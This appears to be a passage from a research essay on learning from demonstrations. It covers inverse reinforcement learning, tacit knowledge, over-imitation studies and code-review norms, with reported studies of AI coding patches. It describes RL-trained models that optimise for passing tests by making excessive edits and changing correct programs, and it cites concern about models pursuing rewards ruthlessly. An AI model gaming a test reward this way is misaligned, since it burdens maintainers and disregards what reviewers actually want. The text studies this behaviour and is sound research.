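The habit of making small repairs could be just as easy to overturn. In the earlier drift example, a policy went from rewriting 20 percent of the time to 80 percent. That is a fourfold increase in probability, or 2 bits on the scale of Byrnes's example. Even if imitation supplied hundreds of bits about how to write Python, 2 more would be enough to make rewriting the normal response. Byrnes takes it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR already leads models to pursue rewards ruthlessly.

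### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

An algorithm can copy a demonstration or treat it as evidence of what the person was trying to achieve. The second approach, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a reward that would explain the person's behavior. An algorithm can then use that reward to train a policy.

The inference needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward:

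$$P(y \mid x, r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

Here $r$ is a guess at what the demonstrator values, and $\lambda$ measures how erratic their choices are. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the person always picks the best option, and when it is very large, they pick almost at random. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each candidate reward after $n$ demonstrations:

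$$P(r \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, r)$$

Suppose a programmer repairs ten functions. For each one they could make a small fix or rewrite the function, both of which would pass, and they make the small fix every time. One candidate reward is "passing only", which values the two repairs equally and gives the small fix a probability of 0.5. Another is "passing with few changes", which values the small fix one point higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the small fix then has a probability of

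$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.731$$

Each small fix therefore favors "passing with few changes" by 0.731 to 0.5, or 1.46 to 1. After ten small fixes, the ratio is $1.46^{10}$, or about 45 to 1. Someone who first thought the two rewards equally likely would now be about 98 percent sure of "passing with few changes". If one of the ten repairs had been a rewrite, the ratio would be only 16 to 1. The verdicts don't help distinguish the two rewards, because under either reward, all ten repairs would be expected to pass.

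The conclusion is firm, but it applies only to these two candidates. The formula depends on the reward divided by $\lambda$, so a strong preference followed erratically looks exactly like a mild preference followed carefully. Adding the same number of points to every option doesn't change the formula's output either.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer rewards from the behavior of people or machines that always choose the best option. They found that many different rewards typically make the same behavior optimal. Even a reward of zero for everything does, since it makes all choices equally good. To choose among these rewards, they suggested favoring those under which the observed behavior beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but only because the researcher has added a rule of thumb that the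 behavior doesn't supply.

### Small edits and the cost of typing

The assumption of erratic choice rules out the zero reward in the repair example, since a programmer who valued nothing would rewrite the function about half the time. But it doesn't rule out the more troublesome possibility that people make small edits because typing takes effort, and would happily rewrite the function if someone else did the typing.

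Call this reward "passing with little typing", and suppose that the extra typing in a rewrite costs one point. The small fix again has a probability of 0.731. Ten small fixes favor "passing with little typing" over "passing only" by the same 45 to 1, but they don't help distinguish it from "passing with few changes". Even after ten thousand small fixes, a person should give those last two explanations the same relative odds as before.

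A programmer may keep a repair small out of respect for the reviewer or to save effort. Rewards based on either motive lead a human to the same repair, but they lead to different behavior when the policy's circumstances differ from the demonstrator's. A language model, for example, doesn't get tired from typing. If programmers keep their edits small out of respect for the reviewer, a model should too. If they are only saving themselves effort, the demonstrations give the model no reason to keep its edits small, though reviewers may have their own reasons to want that.

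Small edits in contest submissions don't establish that the contestants followed a norm of good practice. A contestant repairing their own program, often against a clock, has good reason to change as little as possible even if nobody will ever review the code. Training on these repairs can still teach a model to make small edits.

Observing people in different circumstances can help distinguish the explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove, for a class of problems whose objective includes some randomness in choice, that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For example, a researcher could give programmers an editor that produces a complete, working rewrite at the press of a key. Under "passing with few changes", the small fix still has a probability of 0.731, but under "passing with little typing" its probability is now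 about 0.5. Ten small fixes in that editor would favor "few changes" over "little typing" by 45 to 1.

A record of the work could help in the same way. Suppose a programmer writes a full replacement, looks at it, deletes it and changes one line instead. Saving effort no longer explains the choice, because the replacement was already written. The finished file would be identical to that of a programmer who never considered a rewrite. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because the programmer might also have feared that the rewrite contained a hidden mistake. But that explanation can be tested, for example by checking whether programmers rewrite more when the tests are thorough.

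### Showing and doing

So far the demonstrators have simply been getting on with their work. People often behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A cook who is teaching a beginner to prepare chicken may make a point of washing their hands in plain view. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this as a choice of the demonstration that would best lead an observer to the right reward:

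$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid r) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(r \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $j$ is a demonstration, $P_{\text{observe}}(r \mid j)$ is the probability an observer would assign to the true reward $r$ after seeing $j$, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the teacher favors the clearest demonstration. Someone teaching even numbers could offer the set 2, 2 and 2 or the set 2, 18 and 202. Both contain only even numbers, but the first might leave a beginner thinking the lesson was about the number 2.

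Ho and colleagues had participants move across a grid of colored tiles to a goal, after telling them which colors were safe and which would lose them points. One group simply did the task, and the other was asked to demonstrate it to someone who would later cross a different grid. The first group took efficient routes, while the demonstrators wandered over several kinds of safe tile and sometimes went back and forth between them. Demonstrators returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. Both groups won about the same number of points, so their scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Yet a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from the demonstrators' routes.

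People write most code and prose to get something done rather than to teach. A programmer who wanted to teach restraint might choose examples more deliberately, such as fixing a bug that sits next to ugly but working code and leaving the ugly code alone. That fix is better evidence of a preference for small changes than a fix to a function with nothing else to tidy.

A demonstration meant to teach is also riskier to copy directly. A policy trained to reproduce the showing group's routes token by token would learn to pace back and forth over safe tiles, because SFT weights the teacher's exaggerations the same as the rest of the route.

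## Tacit knowledge and what apprentices learn by watching

Demonstrations are expensive to collect, and they would be unnecessary if practitioners could put everything they know into instructions. Philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about whether they can. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Much of the research on it follows people who learned a craft from other people, so it also shows what learners get from a practitioner beyond seeing the finished product.

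### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position or can't see how to apply it.

More maxims wouldn't help. Ryle attacked the view that an action is intelligent only because the person considers a suitable rule before acting. But people can consider rules badly, such as by picking a maxim that has nothing to do with the position. On that view, considering a rule well would require first considering another rule about how to choose rules, which would require yet another, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. Ryle concluded that skill lies in how a person acts, and that stated rules mainly help people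 who are still learning.

He adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to make the same point about reasoning. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can keep adding statements, and the pupil can accept every one and still be unable to draw the inference.

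Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that having this statement is different from having the skill. Learners acquire the skill through exercises, which a teacher corrects and supplements with examples and advice. Ryle distinguished this training from drill, such as the marching practice that gives a recruit an automatic habit. A recruit trained to read maps learns to notice and correct his own mistakes.

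Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, went further. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how they do it. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) discusses riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers toward the fall, and the resulting curve keeps the bicycle up. For a lean of angle $\theta$ at speed $v$, the radius of that curve is roughly

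$$R = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees at 5 meters per second, the radius is about 29 meters. At half that speed it is about 7 meters, so a slow cyclist has to turn much more sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

### The reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that

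Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view, called intellectualism, in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, a person who knows how to swim knows a fact about some way of moving in the water, namely that it is a way for them to swim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes how intellectualists try to stop Ryle's regress. The regress needs two assumptions: that people must contemplate a fact before they can use it, and that contemplating a fact is itself an action that takes know-how. Carl Ginet challenged the first in 1975. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without forming the thought that this opens the door, yet the action shows that they know it. Stanley and Williamson later challenged the second. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't, so only intentional actions seem to require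 it. A thought can come to mind unintentionally, so contemplating a fact need not take know-how, and the regress can stop.

Defenders of Ryle reply that checking a car's blind spot at the right moment can be intelligent even if the driver never forms an intention to do it. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and applying the right fact is sometimes an intelligent performance, the regress starts again.

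Intellectualists also have to explain why facts so often fail to produce skill. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner correctly believes this but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the fact, but not under the "practical mode of presentation" that knowing how to swim requires. Watching from the poolside doesn't provide it. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces the missing ability under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that the machine can already execute, and a practical grasp of swimming would break swimming into movements that the swimmer can already make.

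The philosophical dispute doesn't settle how much written instructions can teach. Even if know-how is knowledge of a fact, a learner may not acquire it just by hearing the fact stated. Pavese's comparison suggests that how much instructions can teach depends partly on what the learner can already do. It also depends on whether the person writing them knows what to include.

### Building a laser from instructions

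In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied a case where experts wrote instructions for other experts. In 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, after keeping it classified for two years. Gas at atmospheric pressure tends to break down into sparks, so builders had to find a way to produce an even electrical discharge through it. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

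In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The case suited him because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of information he mapped, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a longer period. A single visit was often not enough, and visitors who went home and failed to build the laser then called or visited again. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but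 had never built the laser.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described how someone could follow a circuit diagram and still build a laser that didn't work. The laser had a big, heavy capacitor, which the builder would naturally put on the bench. But the wire from there to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up near the electrode by an elaborate metal frame. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but it didn't show that the length of the wire mattered.

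The experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both methods worked well. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

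Ordinary secrecy explains some of the failures. The early articles served mainly to establish who had built the laser first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they thought to ask about. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result.

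Collins didn't claim that building the laser from written sources was impossible, and he noted that a new, experimental field illustrated his thesis unusually well. But he found a similar problem in a more established kind of work. In the late 1970s or early 1980s, Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western laboratories didn't successfully repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of this roughly 20-year delay to tacit knowledge that hadn't been passed on.

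### Which tacit knowledge could people write down?

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unstated.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated because of the relations between people. An expert may be keeping a secret, may not realize what a newcomer doesn't know, or may never have noticed that a detail matters. The position of the capacitor is an example. Anyone who knows that the wire must be short can write that down in one sentence. People could in principle write down any piece of relational knowledge, but never all of it at once, because they would have to guess what every possible reader doesn't know.

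*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Scientists can describe how a bicycle stays up, partly with the formula above, and engineers could build a machine that uses the description. A rider can't use it because there isn't time to calculate before the bicycle falls. So somatic knowledge can also be written down in principle, but the text may be useless to someone who wants to learn the skill.

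*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one member. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding in traffic also requires a sense of when other people will give way, which differs between cities and changes over time. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins sees individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. Collins thinks nobody knows how to make this knowledge explicit or can foresee how anyone would.

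He may be right about rules, but a learner might be able to acquire collective knowledge from text that never states it as rules. For example, nobody has written down a complete account of when a remark in English sounds curt, yet language models have learned a great deal about this from people's writing. To do so, they need a very large number of examples of the language being used in enough different situations. Conventions that rarely appear in writing, such as those of cyclists at a junction, would be harder to learn this way.

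### What apprenticeship adds to watching

A visitor can learn where a capacitor goes in a device by watching for an afternoon, but apprentices stay for years and spend most of that time working. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger compared several kinds of apprenticeship, including those of midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia and butchers in American supermarkets. They argued that people learn a trade mainly by taking part in it. Newcomers start with small but real tasks at the edge of the work and gradually take on more. Lave and Wenger called this "legitimate peripheral participation", where "legitimate" means that the community accepts the newcomer as belonging there.

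The Liberian tailors taught their apprentices the steps of making clothes in roughly reverse order. Apprentices first learned finishing work, such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and only later cutting the cloth. Beginners' mistakes, such as a badly sewn button, were therefore easy to fix, whereas a bad cut would have ruined the cloth. By the time apprentices learned to cut, they had also handled many finished garments and knew what the pieces had to become.

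An apprenticeship can go wrong when apprentices can't watch skilled work. Some supermarkets put apprentice butchers to work at a wrapping machine, out of sight of the experienced meat cutters. The apprentices were employed in the trade and did useful work, but had little chance to see the skills they were supposed to be learning.

Tailors do most of their work in plain view, whereas someone solving an equation or planning an essay does most of it in their head. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1989), by Allan Collins (not the sociologist Harry Collins), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman, starts from this difference. They wanted teachers of reading, writing and mathematics to work through a task while explaining each choice aloud, then watch students try it and give hints and corrections. The teacher helps with the hard parts at first and withdraws this help as students improve. Students also explain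 their own reasoning and compare it with an expert's.

The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited his students to bring him difficult problems and tried to solve them in class. Students watched him try approaches that failed and decide when to give up on them, which a polished solution on the blackboard would not have shown.

Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown also studied children who read poorly. Teacher and pupil took turns leading a discussion of a text by asking a question about it, summarizing it, clearing up difficulties and predicting what came next. In a small pilot study, the children's comprehension test scores rose from about 15 to 85 percent after some 20 sessions. The method combined demonstration, practice, correction and spoken reasons, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

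A master's spoken explanations can also be wrong. One of the laser builders told Collins that he had four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. He could build the laser, but a student who learned his explanations would have learned at least three wrong ones. Explanations help most when the learner can test them, for instance by changing a detail that the master says is essential and seeing whether the work fails.

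### Copying steps that do nothing

A learner who watches an expert sees useful and useless steps mixed together. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested how learners deal with this. An experimenter used a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box while 3- and 4-year-old children or young chimpanzees watched. Some steps did not help get the reward, such as pushing the tool into a hole in the top of the box, where a barrier kept it from reaching the reward.

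When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees tended to copy the useless steps, which was reasonable because they couldn't see what happened inside. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless steps and went straight for the reward, but the children kept copying them. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines the term as copying actions that the learner can see are unnecessary for the goal.

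The children might have thought that the adult wanted them to copy. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to remove that motive. They first trained 3- to 5-year-olds to spot pointless actions. An experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which actions he had needed. He lavishly praised children who called the feather "silly". Then he opened an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again including pointless actions, told the children they could open it however they wanted, and left the room.

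The children still copied him. For the three objects, the odds of a child performing the useless step were about 147, 22 and 5 times as high as among children who hadn't seen the demonstration. Children who were best at spotting silly actions copied as often as the others. The researchers then told each child that the study was over. Soon after, the experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether the toys were back inside. Copying fell for one of the objects but remained well above the rate among children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he directly told children not to do anything "silly and extra", but this made no significant difference.

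Yet the children didn't always copy the adult's method. One object contained a metal basket, which the adult turned for no reason, sometimes using an awkward handle. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the pointless turn, 78 percent found an easier way to do it.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. They tested this by having an adult perform a useless action on one half of an object and a useful action on the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when the halves were separate, even though the adult did the same thing in both cases. That fits the causal explanation, because even infants seem to expect that objects can't affect each other without contact. But the comparison involved only 29 children, and the difference was barely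 statistically significant.

Later work suggests that confusion about causes doesn't fully explain why learners copy useless actions. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects that left little room for such confusion. Their 94 participants, aged 5 to 8, still copied many useless actions, and older children did so more. If the children were copying because they misunderstood the objects, we would expect the older ones to copy less. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) discuss another explanation, that learners take the actions as the way people ought to do the task, so leaving one out would be a mistake. Obedience to an experimenter can't fully explain the copying either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, zoo visitors watched someone they took for another visitor open a transparent box. Most of them, including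 adults, copied the useless steps without knowing that they were in an experiment.

### When copying passes on an accident

The word "over-imitation" makes this sound like a defect, but copying without understanding is often sensible. Let $q$ be the chance that a puzzling step matters, $c$ the cost of performing it, and $L$ the loss from leaving it out if it does matter. Copying pays on average when

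$$qL > c$$

If a step takes five seconds and wrongly skipping it would waste an hour, copying it is worthwhile whenever the chance that it matters is above 0.14 percent. A visitor who copied the strange metal frame around the laser's capacitor would have built a better laser than one who sensibly simplified the design.

The same policy also passes on accidental details. The laboratory that tried to machine perfect electrodes was copying something the laser didn't require, and it lost far more than five seconds. Hoehl and colleagues mention a more extreme example, the Melanesian "cargo cults", whose members built wooden airplanes and radio stations in the hope of receiving the goods that had arrived with Europeans. They copied the visible activities connected with the goods, but the goods came from factories and ports they had never seen.

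Comparing several experts can help separate necessary steps from incidental habits. Suppose 30 percent of craftspeople pick up a certain useless habit, each independently of the others. The chance that five of them all have it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24 percent, whereas all five must perform any step the work requires. But if the five trained under the same master, they may well share all of the master's habits, so comparing them helps little.

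This test misses steps that are neither necessary for success nor accidental. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives the examples of clinking glasses before drinking and bowing when greeting someone. Clinking doesn't help anyone to drink, so a learner interested only in drinking would soon drop it, as would one who kept only the steps that every successful drinker performs. Whether clinking is useful depends on what the people at the table want from each other, which a learner can't discover by watching the glasses. The readiness to copy pointless steps may therefore be part of how people pick up customs, though it also leaves them with some superstitions.

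### Does unstated knowledge require examples?

People who favor training on demonstrations sometimes argue that because experts know things they haven't stated, only examples can convey this knowledge. The argument also assumes that this knowledge can't be stated, and that knowledge that can't be stated can only be learned from examples.

Relational tacit knowledge is unstated but can be put into words. The laser builders left out the length of the wire, but once somebody noticed that it mattered, a warning was easy to write. In such cases, a written list of criteria might replace many demonstrations, but somebody first has to discover what belongs on the list, often from examples. A photograph of a working laser would have recorded the position of the capacitor even if the photographer didn't think it was important.

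Knowledge that can't be put into words also doesn't have to be taught by example. Polanyi himself noted that the police had witnesses communicate their knowledge of a face by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses who couldn't describe the face could still convey what they knew by recognizing a match, without a demonstration. Learners can also find things out by trying. The Canadians who invented the laser had no one to copy. A British and a French laboratory built a more advanced version within six months of the Canadians, which Collins took as a sign that others could have reinvented the device without reading about it.

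Trial and error worked for the laser because a working laser is easy to recognize. An experimenter who mounts the capacitor in the wrong place gets no beam and can try something else. If two arrangements both produce a beam, and experienced builders prefer one because it is safer to repair, a newcomer can't tell from the beam which to choose. They would need to watch experienced builders or be told by one.

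Examples can also fail to convey what a learner needs. Visitors to successful laboratories often looked closely at a working laser, in a friendly atmosphere, and still missed something crucial. Collins heard of a British group that built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, and the group gave up. The argument for learning from examples is therefore weaker than the slogan "experts know more than they can tell" suggests, but it is still a good one. An example can preserve details that nobody thought to mention, along with irrelevant ones.

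### What a dataset of finished work lacks

An apprentice programmer might fix an off-by-one error by rewriting 60 lines of the function. A senior colleague could send the rewrite back and explain that another team relies on the old behavior, or that nobody has time to review the change. A dataset of finished repairs would contain the colleague's one-line fix, but not the colleague's reply to the apprentice. Training on a learner's own attempts can provide some of this correction, if someone or something can judge them.

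The apprentice can also ask questions. The British laboratories phoned for help after their lasers had failed, so the answers dealt with what they had got wrong. A collection of finished lasers, however large, would have given every laboratory the same information, including much that none of them needed.

Developers could restore some of the other things apprentices get. They can sort examples from easy to hard, much as the tailors ordered their apprentices' tasks, and keep the discussions in which programmers explained and criticized a change. The apprentice's place in a community is harder to reproduce. A programmer who stays on a team has to maintain their own repairs, hears complaints about them months later, and learns which shortcuts colleagues tolerate. A finished repair doesn't record those complaints, and a programmer who never returned to the code may not have heard them.

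An apprentice usually has only a few masters, whereas a dataset can include work by thousands of programmers who never met. Such a dataset makes it much easier to tell a common habit from one person's quirk, but it doesn't show which common habits programmers would object to breaking and which they would give up without noticing.

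## Norms of good practice: the case of program repair

Programmers object to each other's habits mostly in code review. In a shared project, someone who wants to change the code submits a *pull request*, and a person responsible for the project, called a maintainer, decides whether to merge it. Besides working code, maintainers expect the change to follow the project's formatting, include tests and documentation, and alter no more of the program than it has to. These additional expectations are *norms of good practice*, standards that practitioners of a craft hold each other to beyond the success of the result.

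Keeping a repair small is a useful norm to study because the reasons for it are clear and the size of a repair is easy to measure. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PreciseCoder* that the effort of reviewing a repair grows with the size of the edit, not the size of the bug. A needless rewrite can also discard design choices that nobody wrote down, or introduce faults that the tests don't cover. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis of pull requests by coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit a project on their own. The analysis found that maintainers merged larger requests less often, whichever agent had written them. This correlation may not be causal, since larger changes also tend to involve harder tasks.

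Programmers expect a change to be no larger than the task requires. That doesn't always mean changing as few lines as possible, because a new feature needs new code and some functions deserve a rewrite. For a one-line bug in otherwise sound code, the right size is easy to judge.

### What maintainers turn down

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares test results with a manual review of the same code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did these tasks had needed 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed their tests, which the model couldn't see, in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

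Four of those 15 passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing submission up to standard. The sample was tiny and came from two projects with strict standards, and METR's staff judged the submissions rather than the projects' maintainers.

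In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five AI models. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues with tests, and nearly all of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same projects. They did not know which patches were written by people and which by models.

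The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR used 68 percent as the standard for the models. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 24 percent of issues, its adjusted merge rate would be 24/0.68, or about 35 percent, which could then be compared with a test pass rate of, say, 60 percent. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate, while the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it.

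Only part of this gap is about norms. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, problems that better tests could have caught. They rejected others only for their quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 solved only a few more issues to the maintainers' satisfaction than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

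METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized some of the human patches. But they ignored missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap was measured on models that are now more than a year old.

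Neither study shows that RLVR caused the problem, which METR raised only as a hypothesis in 2025. The studies compare finished products that differ in their pretraining data, their demonstrations and much else, and neither study compares the same model before and after training on tests. A model could write verbose code because it learned from verbose programmers, or because earlier training on human preferences rewarded answers that looked thorough. It could also be unfamiliar with a project's conventions.

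### What training on tests does to repairs

To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers have to train the same model with and without it. Zhan and colleagues did this in October 2026 with three Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO on 5,274 Python programs with planted single-line bugs, using only the test result as the reward. They then evaluated the models on 1,205 new buggy programs and 1,512 programs without bugs.

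Their main measure was *edit precision*, roughly the share of the edited lines that the repair needed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training on tests raised the pass rate from 36.5 to 55.1 percent but lowered edit precision from 35.8 to 30.0 percent. The model also became more likely to "repair" correct programs, and the share it left alone fell from 30.6 to 19.3 percent. The larger models changed in the same direction on all three measures, though mostly by less.

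The fall in precision matters more than its size suggests, because the models also repaired more of the programs. Lines that don't help to repair a fault count against precision, so repairing more faults should have made the models more precise even if their habits had stayed the same.

The evidence on edit size is mixed. During training, the small model's average repair grew from about 4 lines to 8. But on the new programs, it edited 13.8 lines on average, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 15.3. The largest model's average rose only from 7.4 to 7.9. Test-only training failed to teach these models restraint, but it didn't consistently make their edits longer.

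It is also unclear why the edits became less precise. In the earlier drift example, rewriting spreads because rewrites pass more often than small fixes. But Zhan and colleagues found that among the untrained models' attempts at the same program, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass (a correlation of about 0.13), so selection at the start of training should have slightly favored small edits. The relationship may have changed as the models learned, or the drift may have been partly random. A KL penalty with a small weight (0.005) didn't prevent the drift.

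The result for correct programs needs careful interpretation too, because the prompt called the program buggy and asked for a fix, so a model that changed something was doing what the user asked. When the researchers instead told the models to return the code unchanged if it had no bugs, every model did so more often, but the effect of training remained. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model left 68.3 percent of correct programs unchanged, and the test-trained one left 51.4 percent. Most of the additional changes were unnecessary but harmless. With the original prompt, the test-trained model edited more of the correct programs than the untrained one but broke slightly fewer of them.

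### Rewarding the lines that matter

Zhan and colleagues then added a term to the reward. For each fault $i$ in a program, they start from the reference repair, replace its fix for that fault with the policy's edit, and run the tests. If the program passes, the policy gets credit for the fault ($\text{fix}_i = 1$). This gives two scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \text{fix}_i, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i \text{fix}_i \,\min\!\left(|\text{ess}_i|,\; |\delta_i^*| + \epsilon\right)$$

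Here $m$ is the number of faults and $\ell$ the number of lines the policy edited. The term $|\text{ess}_i|$ is the size of the smallest part of the policy's edit that still repairs fault $i$, $|\delta_i^*|$ is the size of the reference fix, and $\epsilon$ allows a few extra lines. Recall measures how many faults the policy repaired, and precision measures how much of its editing was necessary. If a program passes all its tests, the policy gets full recall.

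The two scores combine into their harmonic mean, $F_1$, which is high only if both are high. The reward is two-thirds the test result and one-third $F_1$. Suppose a policy repairs an off-by-one error by editing ten lines when one of them would have been enough. Its recall is 1 and its precision 0.1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

and its reward is about 0.73. The one-line fix gets 1. (In training, the algorithm standardizes the test result and $F_1$ separately within each group, and the weights ensure that a passing attempt always ranks above a failing one.)

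The extra term matters most when every attempt in a group passes. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, which made up 51 percent of all groups in one of the researchers' runs. With $F_1$ in the reward, the algorithm can still rank the attempts by how much unnecessary editing they contain.

| Model and reward | Pass rate (%) | Edit precision (%) | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone (%) |
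|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| 4B, tests and size penalty | 53.3 | 58.6 | 3.7 | 43.3 |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| 27B, untrained | 72.9 | 49.8 | 7.4 | 31.1 |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| 27B, tests and size penalty | 77.3 | 77.0 | 2.7 | 44.4 |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.6 | 45.8 |

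PreciseCoder edited far fewer lines than test-only training and passed about as often. But a cruder method, EA-GRPO (the size penalty in the table), achieved most of the same improvement in precision without needing a reference repair. It lowers the reward for passing repairs that change more lines than the others in their group.

The habit carried over to tasks unlike the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model resolved 32.7 percent of issues, compared with 28.1 percent after test-only training. Its successful patches averaged 29 percent longer than the human ones, compared with 58 percent longer after test-only training. At 27 billion parameters, these differences were much smaller.

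The reward taught the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model to return correct code unchanged more often, but not to recognize quickly that the code was fine, so its restraint looks less like a programmer's. The model used all 16,384 tokens it was allowed on 99 percent of correct programs. It kept proposing bugs and rejecting them, and wrote "I found it" about 35 times per program. When its reasoning stopped before the limit, it usually edited the code.

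### Planted bugs and excess edits

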